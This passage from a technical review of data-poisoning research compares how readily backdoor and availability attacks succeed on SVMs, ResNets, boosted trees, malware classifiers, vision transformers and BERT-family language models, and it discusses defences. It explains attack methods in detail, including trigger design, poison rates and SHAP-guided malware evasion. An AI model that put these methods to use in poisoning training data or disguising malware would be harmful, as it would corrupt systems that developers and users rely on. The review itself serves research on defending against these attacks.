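They then compared clean accuracy and backdoor success at 10% poison across ten settings for each linear model and fifty for the RBF SVM. They found a range of settings in which clean accuracy was high and the backdoor failed. For the RBF SVM, λ mattered more than γ, and the best settings combined a large λ with a small γ, so that the boundary could not bend sharply around individual images.

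The weights behaved much as Manoj and Blum's theory would suggest. As β rose, the norm of a linear classifier's weights usually grew, and a strong penalty on the norm hinders this growth. An RBF SVM with a large γ and a small λ was already flexible enough to learn the backdoor without such growth. The classifiers for the digits 5 and 2 were complex before poisoning, and their weights did not have to grow either.

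The paper also lists the seven training images that most influenced a classifier's answer to a test image. For complex classifiers, many of these seven contained the trigger, but for simple ones they did not.

Cinà and colleagues found that a stronger trigger shrank the range of hyperparameter settings that combined high clean accuracy with a failed backdoor. This happened both when they doubled the side of each patch, from 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10, and when they raised the maximum intensity of the Imagenette pattern from 10 to 75. The norm argument can explain this. A patch with twice the side has four times the pixels and, at the same brightness, twice the length as a vector, so the weights need only half the norm to change the score by the same amount. A designer who tunes hyperparameters as a defence against a weak trigger may therefore pick a setting that a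 stronger one defeats.

### Which linear classifiers resist

One sentence in the paper appears to contradict this. In their 2022 preprint, Cinà and colleagues wrote that for linear classifiers the resistant region "equals low-regularized classifiers", and they kept the sentence in the 2024 journal version. But the curves in both versions become steeper as λ falls. In the journal version, they also attribute the failed backdoors in the same plots to small slopes "induced by a strong regularization", and conclude that designers should regularise as much as accuracy allows.

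The most likely explanation is that the paper confuses λ with C, the SVM setting that equals 1/λ. It gives 0.00001 as the smallest λ tested on Imagenette but plots curves for λ = 100,000, which corresponds to C = 0.00001. One image caption also describes an SVM with λ = 0.01 as highly complex, while another describes λ = 0.001 as low complexity. These labels are backwards for λ but would be correct if the numbers were values of C. Low C means strong regularisation, so the odd sentence probably refers to classifiers with a low C. The rest of the paper's evidence also supports strong regularisation for linear models.

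### ResNet-18 against ResNet-50

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pre-trained networks on all ten classes of Imagenette. The attack relabelled each triggered image as the next class in the list, and it succeeded when the network gave a triggered test image that next label. Because the derivative is unstable for deep networks, they measured the slope as the change in loss between β = 0 and a small value such as 0.01.

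| Network | Passes over the data | Success, 5% poison | Success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | θ, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% | 95.9% | 0.9955 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97.4% | 0.9986 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% | 97.8% | 0.9965 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 0.9992 |

After 10 passes, the larger network's backdoor success rate was 30 points higher than the smaller network's at 5% poison, but only six points higher at 15%. The gap narrows largely because success rates can't exceed 100%. At 5% poison, the smaller network resisted 58% of triggered images and the larger one 28%. At 15%, they resisted 12% and 6%, so the smaller network resisted about twice as often at both poison levels.

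For networks, the final success rate is a safer measure than the slope. The slope ranks ResNet-18 after 50 passes above ResNet-50 after 10, although the backdoor worked far less often on ResNet-18. One possible reason is that longer training makes a network more confident. A confident clean network gives the attacker's label a very low probability, so its loss on triggered images starts higher and can fall further. Undoing the rescaling supports this explanation, since the loss then fell by about 8.8 between β = 0 and β = 1 for ResNet-18 after 50 passes, compared with 7.6 for ResNet-50 after 10.

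The comparison between 10 and 50 training passes keeps the architecture fixed, so it is good evidence that longer training increased backdoor success, by 9 to 11 points at 5% poison and by less than a point at 15%. Accuracy on clean data also rose with longer training, so stopping early meant a less accurate classifier.

Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 changes more than capacity. ResNet-50 has roughly twice as many parameters, but it also uses a different kind of block, passes 2,048 features to its last layer instead of 512, and starts from different pre-trained weights. Cinà and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training passes for both networks, and the larger one may have learned more from each pass. Its clean accuracy after 10 passes was already higher than that of ResNet-18 after 50. They also do not report how much results varied across repeated runs. One could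 isolate the effect of network size by widening one architecture in steps, training every version to the same clean accuracy, and repeating each run several times.

*IU* (2026), which describes a barely visible trigger that works on any image, also reports higher attack success on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18 under the same settings. Clean accuracy was again higher on ResNet-50 as well.

### Boosted trees and networks on insurance data

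*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* compares a neural network and boosted trees at three sizes each on the health insurance problem, where the models predict the amount a customer will claim. The network had 52,291, 14,371 or 2,641 parameters, and the boosted trees had a maximum of 41, 25 or 10 leaves per tree. The experimenters added up to 30 copies of one invented customer record with a low claim and measured how far the prediction for that record fell.

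The smaller tree models resisted the attack better. The three networks showed no apparent difference in resistance, although the largest had about twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper suggests that early stopping may have hidden an effect. Early stopping ends training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving, so it can keep a large network from using all its capacity.

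On the second problem, detecting fraudulent car insurance claims, the models were already small, so the experimenters enlarged them. The network grew from 701 parameters to 11,501 and 43,001, and the largest version was slightly less robust. Raising the boosted trees' leaf limit from 52 to 100 and 150 made no notable difference. The trees became drastically less robust only when the experimenters allowed 500 leaves, more trees and much smaller leaves together.

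The paper suggests that other settings may have prevented the higher leaf limits from taking effect, and its figures support this. Every leaf had to hold at least 170 records, and each tree trained on about 36% of the data. With roughly 15,000 training records, no tree could have had more than about 35 leaves, so limits of 52 and 150 had the same effect. In the most complex version, the minimum fell to 20 records per leaf. A small group of identical poisoned records could then fill its own leaf, whereas under the higher minimum it had to share one with many honest claims.

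The paper describes the comparison between trees and networks as inexact because the two have entirely different structures, and nobody can tell whether reducing the number of leaves is equivalent to reducing the number of neurons. The size comparison is also limited for both families because it tracks the prediction for the record that the attacker duplicated, so it measures how readily a model memorises one record. A useful backdoor has to work on other records that share only the trigger, and the paper does not report how that depends on model size.

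### Malware classifiers

Developers of antivirus software train classifiers on files that outsiders submit, so an attacker can add files to the training data. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker cannot choose labels, because independent antivirus engines assign them. The attacker gives harmless programs a particular combination of feature values, such as a certain file size and number of sections, and submits them, and the engines correctly label them harmless. If the classifier learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmlessness, the attacker can disguise malware by adding the combination to it.

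They chose the combination using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's decision. They tried three strategies. The first two pick influential features, and one gives them rare values while the other gives them common values that are only weakly associated with the class. The third, which they call the combined strategy, copies values that occur together in real harmless files, so that the poisoned files resemble ordinary ones.

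The attacks targeted boosted trees, a random forest, a linear SVM and a neural network, but only the boosted trees and the network were tested on the same data with the same attack budget. Both were trained on 600,000 Windows programs described by 2,351 features. The boosted model had 100 trees with 31 leaves each, and the network had four layers. The table shows the share of previously detected malware that evaded detection after a 16-feature trigger was added, averaged over five runs.

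| Strategy | Model | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Boosted trees | 98.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Rare values | Neural network | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Common, uninformative values | Boosted trees | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Common, uninformative values | Neural network | 79.0% | 63.2% | 46.2% |
| Combined | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Combined | Neural network | 88.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% |

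The network was harder to backdoor in every comparison and slightly more accurate on clean data. Under two of the strategies, adding more poison weakened the attack on it, which the paper does not explain. Enlarging the trigger helped the attacker more than adding poison did. With 128 features and 1% poison, over 98% of the malware got past the network under all three strategies.

Severi and colleagues computed a separate trigger for each model, so the trees might have faced a better-designed attack. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a trigger designed on the network still lowered the boosted trees' detection of marked malware by about 82 points at 1% poison. A tree can isolate an unusual feature value with one or two splits, which may be why it needs a smaller trigger. The network was also trained with dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random neurons at each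 step, which may have made it rely less on a few features.

It was less clear which model was more resistant when the attacker could change only the 17 features that are easy to edit in a working program. At 1% poison, the strategy with rare values got 59% of the marked malware past the network and 41% past the trees, while the combined strategy got 15% past the network and 17% past the trees. Because either model's advantage depends on which features the attacker can edit, we can infer little from it about the models' capacity.

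The other two models had different tasks. A random forest trained on 10,000 PDF files let through about 79% of marked malware at 1.5% poison, though results at lower rates varied widely. A linear SVM for Android apps let through about 57% at 2% poison. The trigger occupied 30 of the SVM's more than 545,000 features, and the attacker designed it on a different model. Both types of model can learn such a backdoor, but these results can't be used to rank the SVM against the forest, or either against the other two models.

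### Four convolutional networks

For images, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared pre-trained versions of AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all convolutional networks, under the same set of triggers. They adapted each network to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The trigger was a single-colour square with sides 4, 6 or 8% as long as the image's. They varied its colour and position, poisoned between 0.5 and 2% of the training images, and ran each experiment five times.

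VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. Abad and colleagues suggest this is due to capacity, since VGG-19 has the most neurons of the four and could store the trigger from fewer examples. The difference was clearest at the lowest poison rate. As the rate increased, the attack became about as successful on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet as on VGG-19.

AlexNet fits this explanation poorly. Standard AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, roughly as many as ResNet-152 and about nine times as many as GoogLeNet, yet both of those networks were easier to backdoor. Abad and colleagues doubt that size alone explains AlexNet's resistance. They note that AlexNet and VGG-19 end in very similar three-layer blocks but apply dropout at different points in them, though they are not sure that dropout is the cause either.

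The training procedure also differed between the networks. In VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, Abad and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals throughout the network. On AlexNet, this gave the backdoor a success rate of almost 0%, so they retrained its whole final block, which has more than 54 million weights. The last layer of ResNet-152 has only about 20,000 for ten classes. AlexNet therefore had far more trainable weights than the others but was still the hardest to backdoor. It has no batch-normalisation layers, so its frozen early layers could not adapt to the trigger, whereas those of the other three networks could adapt a little. This difference may matter more than the number of trainable weights, which would agree with Seddik and Seddik's theory that a backdoor becomes easier once training can change the features.

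Small changes to the trigger often had a larger effect than the choice of network. On CIFAR-10, at a 1% poisoning rate, enlarging a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's side raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. On MNIST, a white square succeeded against AlexNet about 10% of the time at its two smaller sizes and 80% of the time at its largest. On TinyImageNet, triggers in the corners mostly failed against every network, while triggers in the middle worked. A ranking of architectures based on one trigger may therefore not hold for another.

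### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them together, using a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch affects the others. A plain vision transformer has to learn to look for small local patterns, which a convolutional network is built to do, so a small trigger could in principle be harder for the transformer to learn.

The protection is partial at best. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) planted backdoors in vision transformers using two attacks developed for convolutional networks, including the BadNets patch. Later results suggest that the attacker may need more poison. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the BadNets attack failed with 1% poison on ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16, the tiny and small versions of a standard vision transformer, and the experimenters raised the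 rate to 10%. However, they fine-tuned models pre-trained on clean data, so the result reflects the pre-training as well as the architecture.

*IU* reports lower attack success on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks at equal poison rates, and attributes the gap to the different features that the two kinds of network rely on. The comparison favours the transformer, because the attack used a convolutional network to generate its trigger. An attacker who designed the trigger on a transformer might succeed more often against the transformer than against the convolutional networks.

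*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) provides the best-matched recent comparison. It tests backdoor attacks on several segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of one to the whole image, using a collection of driving scenes. Two of them, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and the transformer Swin-T, are almost the same size and were about equally easy to backdoor. Swin-T restricts attention to small windows and combines them at several scales, much as a convolutional network does. ViT-B and DeiT-S, transformers in which every patch can attend to every other from the start, learned small local triggers less reliably but remained clearly vulnerable.

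The experimenters conclude that local processing, which both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have, helps a model learn a small trigger. Model size does not explain the pattern, since ViT-B has about three times as many parameters as Swin-T and was harder to backdoor. However, the four models also differ in ways other than locality, and the explanation applies to small triggers. A trigger spread over the whole image would reach every patch of a transformer at once.

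Architecture also affects how well defences work after an attack. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defences that work well on convolutional networks perform much worse on vision transformers. A developer who switches to a transformer because it learns a corner patch less readily may therefore find it harder to remove any backdoor the model does learn.

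## Experiments with availability attacks on deep networks

Adding a few per cent of crafted images to a training set can lower a deep network's accuracy by roughly one to fourteen percentage points, while slightly altering every training image can reduce it to chance or below. The two attacks exploit different weaknesses, and under neither does accuracy loss consistently rise or fall with model complexity.

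### Adding crafted images

Lu and colleagues attacked models of different complexity on each of two datasets. The models were logistic regression, a three-layer network and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker could add poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean training set, or about 1,260 images for MNIST.

Their attack uses the formula for the effect of moving a poison point, but without inverting the curvature matrix. They solve for the one vector they need by multiplying the matrix with trial vectors, without ever storing the matrix. The generator network that makes the poison learns first to reproduce clean images and then to distort them. The attack alternates one update of the generator with 20 updates of the classifier, so that the generator responds to a classifier that has adapted to the poison. The distorted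 images keep their original labels. A new classifier then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Points lost, 3% false labels | Points lost, 3% crafted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
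| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Lu and colleagues conclude from the MNIST results that neural networks are generally more robust than logistic regression, and that convolutional networks are more robust still. On CIFAR-10 the order reverses, since the ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the much smaller network. The MNIST order also reverses if robustness is measured by the relative increase in error. The attack multiplied the error of logistic regression by 1.4, that of the three-layer network by 1.8 and that of the convolutional network by 2.3. The convolutional network was still the most accurate of the three after the attack, mainly because it was the most accurate before.

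The attack was also not the strongest possible against each model. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poison made for logistic regression itself did.

### Which bad parameters an attacker can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether such small drops in accuracy reflect weak attacks or a real limit. They first changed a trained model's parameters until its accuracy fell, then looked for poisoned data that would lead ordinary training to those same parameters.

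Training can settle at a target w only if the slope of the total loss is zero there. Let g(D) and g(P) be the average slopes at w over the clean data and the poison, and let ε be the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones. The poison then has to satisfy

g(D) + ε · g(P) = 0.

Their attack, Gradient Canceling, adjusts the poison images until the left side is as close to zero as it can get.

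For two-class logistic regression, the condition gives a simple threshold. At a harmful w, many clean points lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and training could reduce their loss by shrinking the weights. The poison has to resist this. A poison point on the right side of the boundary favours larger weights, but only weakly once the model classifies it with confidence. If t is the point's score, positive on the right side, its resistance is t/(1 + eᵗ), which never exceeds about 0.278. The attacker therefore needs

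ε ≥ w·g(D) / 0.278.

For example, if w·g(D) is 0.1 and there are 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs at least 360 poison points, wherever they are. The squared loss has no such minimum, because a point's influence keeps growing with its distance, as it did with the nearest-mean classifier.

For neural networks, applying the same reasoning to the last layer gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. With ten classes, the proven threshold is about a quarter of the value given by the two-class formula. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report the two-class value, shown below, because it predicted their results better.

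| Data and model | Points lost at the target | Threshold | Lost at 3% poison | Lost at 10% | Lost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 115% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.03 | 248% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 98% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 129% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
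| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 108% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

At 3% poisoning, the convolutional network lost almost nine times as much accuracy as under the 2022 attack, which means that much of its earlier resistance was due to the weakness of that attack. It also lost more accuracy than the three-layer network, whereas it had lost less under the 2022 attack. The large loss for logistic regression cannot be compared with the others because the attack on it used a far more damaging target.

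An attacker can do serious damage without reaching the threshold. At 3% poison, every model was far below its threshold, yet the ResNet-18 suffered more than 60% of the damage that its target parameters would cause. The threshold also applies only to one exact set of parameters, and other sets may do the same harm. Halving all the weights of the logistic regression target changes none of its labels, but it lowers the threshold from 115% to 54% and nearly doubles the loss at 3% poison, from 22.97 to 44.11 points. As the weights shrink towards zero, so does the threshold. An attacker who can use arbitrarily extreme inputs could therefore, in theory, ruin two-class logistic regression with very little poison.

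Real systems usually restrict the inputs. When Lu and colleagues kept the poison within the range of the clean MNIST images, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the three-layer network and 5.87 for the convolutional network. These drops are roughly half those in the table, and they're more realistic for an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) targets ReLU units, which many networks use and which output zero for any negative input. A unit that outputs zero for every training image receives no further updates and is said to be dead. On MNIST, the paper's poisoned samples caused accuracy losses that were still substantial after five passes over the data. Under some other attack settings, accuracy recovered almost completely within five passes, so showing that the damage lasts would require longer runs.

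### Why larger training sets were harder to poison

Lu and colleagues also ran two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes, keeping the poison at 3%. The attacks did less damage as the training set grew. Older experiments with tiny training sets, such as the support vector machine attack on 100 images, may therefore exaggerate the danger.

The experiment does not identify the cause. A small training set may leave parts of the boundary poorly determined, so a few bad points can move it easily. This would fit the theory, in which more data helps a learner withstand the same share of poison. The attacks may also optimise the poison less well as the training set grows, since they optimise points one at a time and need more of them. The reachability condition depends only on the ratio of poison to clean data and the average slope, so for a fixed target, a larger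 training set alone would not make the attack harder. Running Gradient Canceling towards the same target with training sets of several sizes could separate these explanations.

### Do networks simply memorise the bad points?

A common explanation for the small losses is that a large network has enough capacity to memorise poisoned points without changing its predictions on other inputs. Demontis and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for random forests.

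Memorisation can't explain the false-label results, even though they look like support for this idea. Lu and colleagues define the attack as copying some training images, giving the copies false labels and adding them to a set that still contains the originals. A network produces the same output for identical images, so it cannot fit both labels. Its output for those images has to be a compromise, and the other images of each class then determine what it learns.

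They also tried this attack with as many false copies as clean images. The three-layer network lost 0.1 points and the convolutional network 0.07. If the false labels are random, the right label remains by far the most common, as in the malware study. In their other MNIST runs, however, the false label was always 10 minus the true one. Under that rule, most images would appear equally often with the right label and a wrong one, and no classifier could tell which was right. The false labels in this test were therefore probably random, and the small losses fit an earlier finding by Rolnick and colleagues, cited in the paper, that deep networks tolerate massive label noise.

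A network can memorise false labels, and how much it memorises depends on how long it trains. Gradient descent learns patterns that many examples share before the quirks of single examples. Suppose 1,000 images share a feature, one mislabelled image has a quirk of its own, and a linear model minimises the squared loss. Each step removes a fraction of the remaining error proportional to the number of images with the feature. If a step halves the error on the shared feature, it removes only 0.05% of the error on the quirk. After ten steps, the model has learned 99.9% of the shared pattern and 0.5% of the false label. It needs about 1,400 steps to learn half of the false label.

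Early stopping should therefore help against isolated false labels. It should help less against poisoned examples that share a feature, because the model learns that feature as quickly as a real one. Lu and colleagues trained all their networks for 100 passes, so their results don't show whether early stopping helps.

For crafted images, the memorisation explanation remains possible but weak. If it were right, a network with more capacity would fit the poison and keep its clean accuracy. The networks in the 2023 experiments had plenty of capacity but still lost 6 to 14 points at 3% poison. A proper test would be to train one network at several widths and check whether each version fits the poison and whether its predictions on nearby clean images change.

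### Altering every training image

The unlearnable examples introduced at the start rely on a faint feature that many images share. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) made their poisoned images with a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. For each training image, they searched for the small change that most increased this network's loss, taking 250 steps and changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They kept the true labels, then trained new networks on the altered images.

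| Network | Clean training | Changes of up to 4 levels | Changes of up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 41.06% | 7.03% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 7.16% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% |

Four of the five networks did worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only about 6% of the same images without the changes. Random noise of the same size did little harm, leaving accuracy at 90.52%. The length of the search matters too, since *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that altered images from a 20-step search fail to mislead training.

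Fowl and colleagues attribute the result to features of the wrong class. A change that makes a trained network classify a picture of a dog as a cat adds faint cat features to the picture. A new network trained on the altered picture learns to associate these features with the label "dog", and later misclassifies real cats as dogs. To test this, they relabelled the altered images with the classes the original network had assigned to them. The accuracy of a new ResNet-18 rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

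On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a version of the attack that pushed every image of a class towards the same wrong class lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

### How much of the data the attacker needs

These attacks need far more access to the training data than adding 3% of images does. Lu and colleagues measured this with error-minimising noise, an earlier kind of unlearnable example that makes each image easier to fit, so the network learns little from the image's content.

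| Share of CIFAR-10 images altered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 accuracy | 94.95% | 94.38% | 93.10% | 91.90% | 86.85% | 19.93% |

Most of the damage appears only in the last step. When they used the noise on a 3% batch of added images, the ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 for their own attack. Fowl and colleagues also found that the damage depends on how much of the training data is altered. With a fifth of the images left clean, their ResNet-18 reached 88.23%, about the same as the 87.90% it reached when trained on the clean fifth alone. The altered images therefore added little to what the network learned from the clean ones and did not interfere with it.

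However, an attacker has to alter nearly all the training images of the targeted class, not nearly all of the data set. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) altered all the images of a single CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7% on the other nine. In a face recognition test with 10,575 people, they altered the training pictures of only 50. The network recognised those 50 in 13.6% of test pictures and the others in more than 80%. Someone who controls every training image of one class can therefore mount a subpopulation attack with a small share of the total data.

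### The easy-cue explanation

Yu and colleagues proposed that unlearnable examples act as shortcuts, or easy cues. They subtracted the clean images from the altered ones to isolate the perturbations, then trained a linear model to predict each image's label from its perturbation. The model fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the labels in the five versions they tried, while a linear model trained on the clean images fitted only 49.9%.

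*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment that added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 still reached about 90% accuracy when each image had its own noise, but only about 10% when all images of a class had the same noise. The amount of noise was the same in both cases, but only the noise shared within a class predicts the label.

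Yu and colleagues then made perturbations without using a network to optimise them. They drew random points around a different centre for each class, turned the numbers into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and added the result to the images at low intensity. This took less than three seconds and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 13.5%.

The larger ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 14.9%, within about half a point of the smaller network's, and the gap was similarly small on the other data sets. VGG-11 had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 28.3%. Extra capacity gives no protection here because the cue is simple enough for any of these networks to learn.

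### Where linear separability falls short

One of Yu and colleagues' experiments shows that linear separability is not sufficient for a successful attack, although they describe it as sufficient. When they left out the step that spreads each number over a block of pixels, test accuracy stayed high, even though a linear model could still separate the classes. Training randomly cropped and flipped the images, which apparently destroyed the fine-grained noise.

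Linear separability isn't necessary either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built noise in which each pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the eight pixels before it in a 3-by-3 window. Each class has its own weights, but the starting values are random, so the noise looks different in every image. A one-dimensional version shows why this defeats a linear model:

- In class A, each number is the average of the previous two, as in 4, 0, 2, 1, 1.5.
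- In class B, each number is 1.5 times the last one minus half the one before, as in 4, 0, −2, −3, −3.5.

Changing the starting values can make the number at any position in either sequence high or low, so no fixed weighting of positions reveals the class. A small filter that compares each number with the average of the previous two always outputs zero in class A but usually doesn't in class B. A convolutional network slides filters like this across an image, and a three-layer network with hand-set weights can classify the noise perfectly.

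In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) later fitted a linear model to this noise alone. It got only 39.58% of the training labels right, compared with 53.88% on clean images. Yet when a ResNet-18 was trained on the altered images, its accuracy still fell to chance. These results are consistent with a weaker form of the easy-cue explanation, in which the cue has to be easy for the architecture that the victim trains. A linear model may therefore be safe from some cues that ruin a convolutional network, though fitting the noise alone does not show how accurate a linear model trained on the poisoned images would be.

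In many cases, poisoned networks still learn something useful about the real content of the pictures, but their last layer relies on the cue. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze the inner layers of poisoned networks and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 69.99% for a network poisoned with Fowl and colleagues' altered images, compared with 35.97% for a network with random inner layers. Six of eleven unlearnable data sets produced features that gave accuracy at least ten points higher than random features did. Most of the sets made with error-minimising noise fell short of that margin, and one produced features worse than random.

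Training length also mattered. With the autregressive noise, and with random noise shared by each class, test accuracy peaked early and then fell to chance. Stopping at the peak would have preserved some accuracy, but the developer would need clean test images to detect the peak. With the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues, accuracy was low throughout, so early stopping would not have helped.

### Countermeasures that restore accuracy

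The most reliable countermeasure has been adversarial training. At each step, the developer slightly changes the training images to increase the network's current loss as much as possible, then trains on the result. This makes faint cues unreliable, so the network has to use features that survive small changes. Against Fowl and colleagues' attack, adversarial training restored a ResNet-18's accuracy to 83.01%. Smoothing the images, adding random noise, cutting out patches and blending images all left accuracy below 16%. Training with clipped and noisy updates reached 24.61%.

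Adversarial training needs much more computation than standard training, and it lowers accuracy even when the training data is clean. On clean ImageNet images, it reduces a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. A developer who suspects tampering but isn't sure may not want to accept these drawbacks.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose a defense for cases where all images of a class share one linearly separable pattern. They train a linear model on the altered images, and the model learns the easy patterns first. They then remove from every image the directions that this model uses, at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, and train the network on what remains. They report that this often works better than adversarial training and takes a fraction of the computation. Because the method depends on linear cues, the autoregressive noise should be much harder to remove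 this way.

Later research has developed both attacks and defenses. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes newer perturbations designed to survive image distortions and defensive training, or to transfer between architectures. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes a countermeasure that uses adversarially chosen distortions during training. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, lists recent work that explains unlearnable examples in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This explanation does not require the cue to be linear.

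Unlearnable examples work less well on pretrained networks, a weakness that *When Priors Backfire* studies. A network that already has good features for real pictures gains less from a false cue. Most of the experiments above used networks trained from scratch, so they may overstate the danger to a developer who fine-tunes a model trained on clean data.

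## Studies of scale: do larger models poison more easily?

Most studies that compare small and large models find the larger ones learn the behaviour an attacker wants more readily, but few vary only size. The most direct evidence on classifiers comes from studies of subpopulation poisoning. Much of the other evidence comes from large language models, which write text instead of choosing among a few classes.

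### When a subgroup decides its own label

Gupta and colleagues start from the idea that a large model's prediction for an input depends mostly on training examples from the same subgroup. Suppose a developer trains a two-class model many times on the same data, with different random starts, and records how often the trained models put a given input in class 1. The learner is δ-local if, for every input, this rate is within δ of its subgroup's average. When δ is 0, the rate is the same for every input in a subgroup.

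Their theorem covers only δ = 0 and a learner that makes as few training mistakes as possible. Such a learner gives each subgroup its most common label, so an attacker who flips more than half of a subgroup's labels changes the prediction for every member. If the subgroup makes up a share γ of the population and there are n training examples, the probability that the attack fails is at most exp(−9γn/5). For a subgroup with ten expected examples, this bound is about one in 66 million. The theorem allows the attacker 2γn flips, twice the subgroup's expected size, because the number of subgroup examples in a random sample varies.

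Model size does not appear in the theorem and matters only because the learner must be able to label each subgroup independently of its neighbours, which a flexible model can do but a rigid one often can't. Gupta and colleagues illustrated this with clusters of points in a plane. When they poisoned one cluster, the boundary of logistic regression barely moved, because correctly labelled clusters nearby held it in place. A network with two layers and 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

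By the same reasoning, a more local model should do better than a rigid one as long as fewer than half of a subgroup's labels are false, because the correct label is still the most common in that subgroup.

### Damage by model size and subgroup size

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three data sets. They trained logistic regression and five small networks to predict income from the Adult census records, and four pretrained BERT-family language models to recognise toxic internet comments from CivilComments. They also trained ResNets with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters to predict gender from the celebrity photographs in CelebA. Each attack flipped labels in one subgroup, such as non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, and the researchers measured how much accuracy the model lost on that subgroup.

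With two-thirds of a subgroup's labels flipped, the largest model lost on average 89% more accuracy than the smallest on Adult, 45% more on CivilComments and 22% more on CelebA. With half flipped, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero. On CivilComments, DistilBERT ended up less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 subgroups, so the larger models did not simply have more accuracy to lose.

The table shows the average loss on CivilComments in percentage points. The models have roughly 4, 29, 42 and 66 million parameters, from left to right.

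| Labels flipped | Subgroup size | BERT Tiny | BERT Small | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Under 200 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| One third | 200–5,000 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| One third | Over 5,000 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 17.6 | 13.4 |
| Two thirds | Under 200 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Two thirds | 200–5,000 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Two thirds | Over 5,000 | 83.7 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 82.9 |

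Model size made the most difference in medium-sized subgroups. When the attacker flipped two-thirds of the labels on 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, BERT Tiny lost 2 points on that subgroup and BERT Medium lost 82. In the largest subgroups, the same attack badly damaged every model about equally, since so many false labels can move even a rigid decision boundary.

When only a third of the labels in the largest subgroups were flipped, the order reversed and damage fell steadily as the models grew, which is what local dependence predicts. The medium-sized subgroups don't fit that prediction, because larger models were damaged more even though most labels were still correct.

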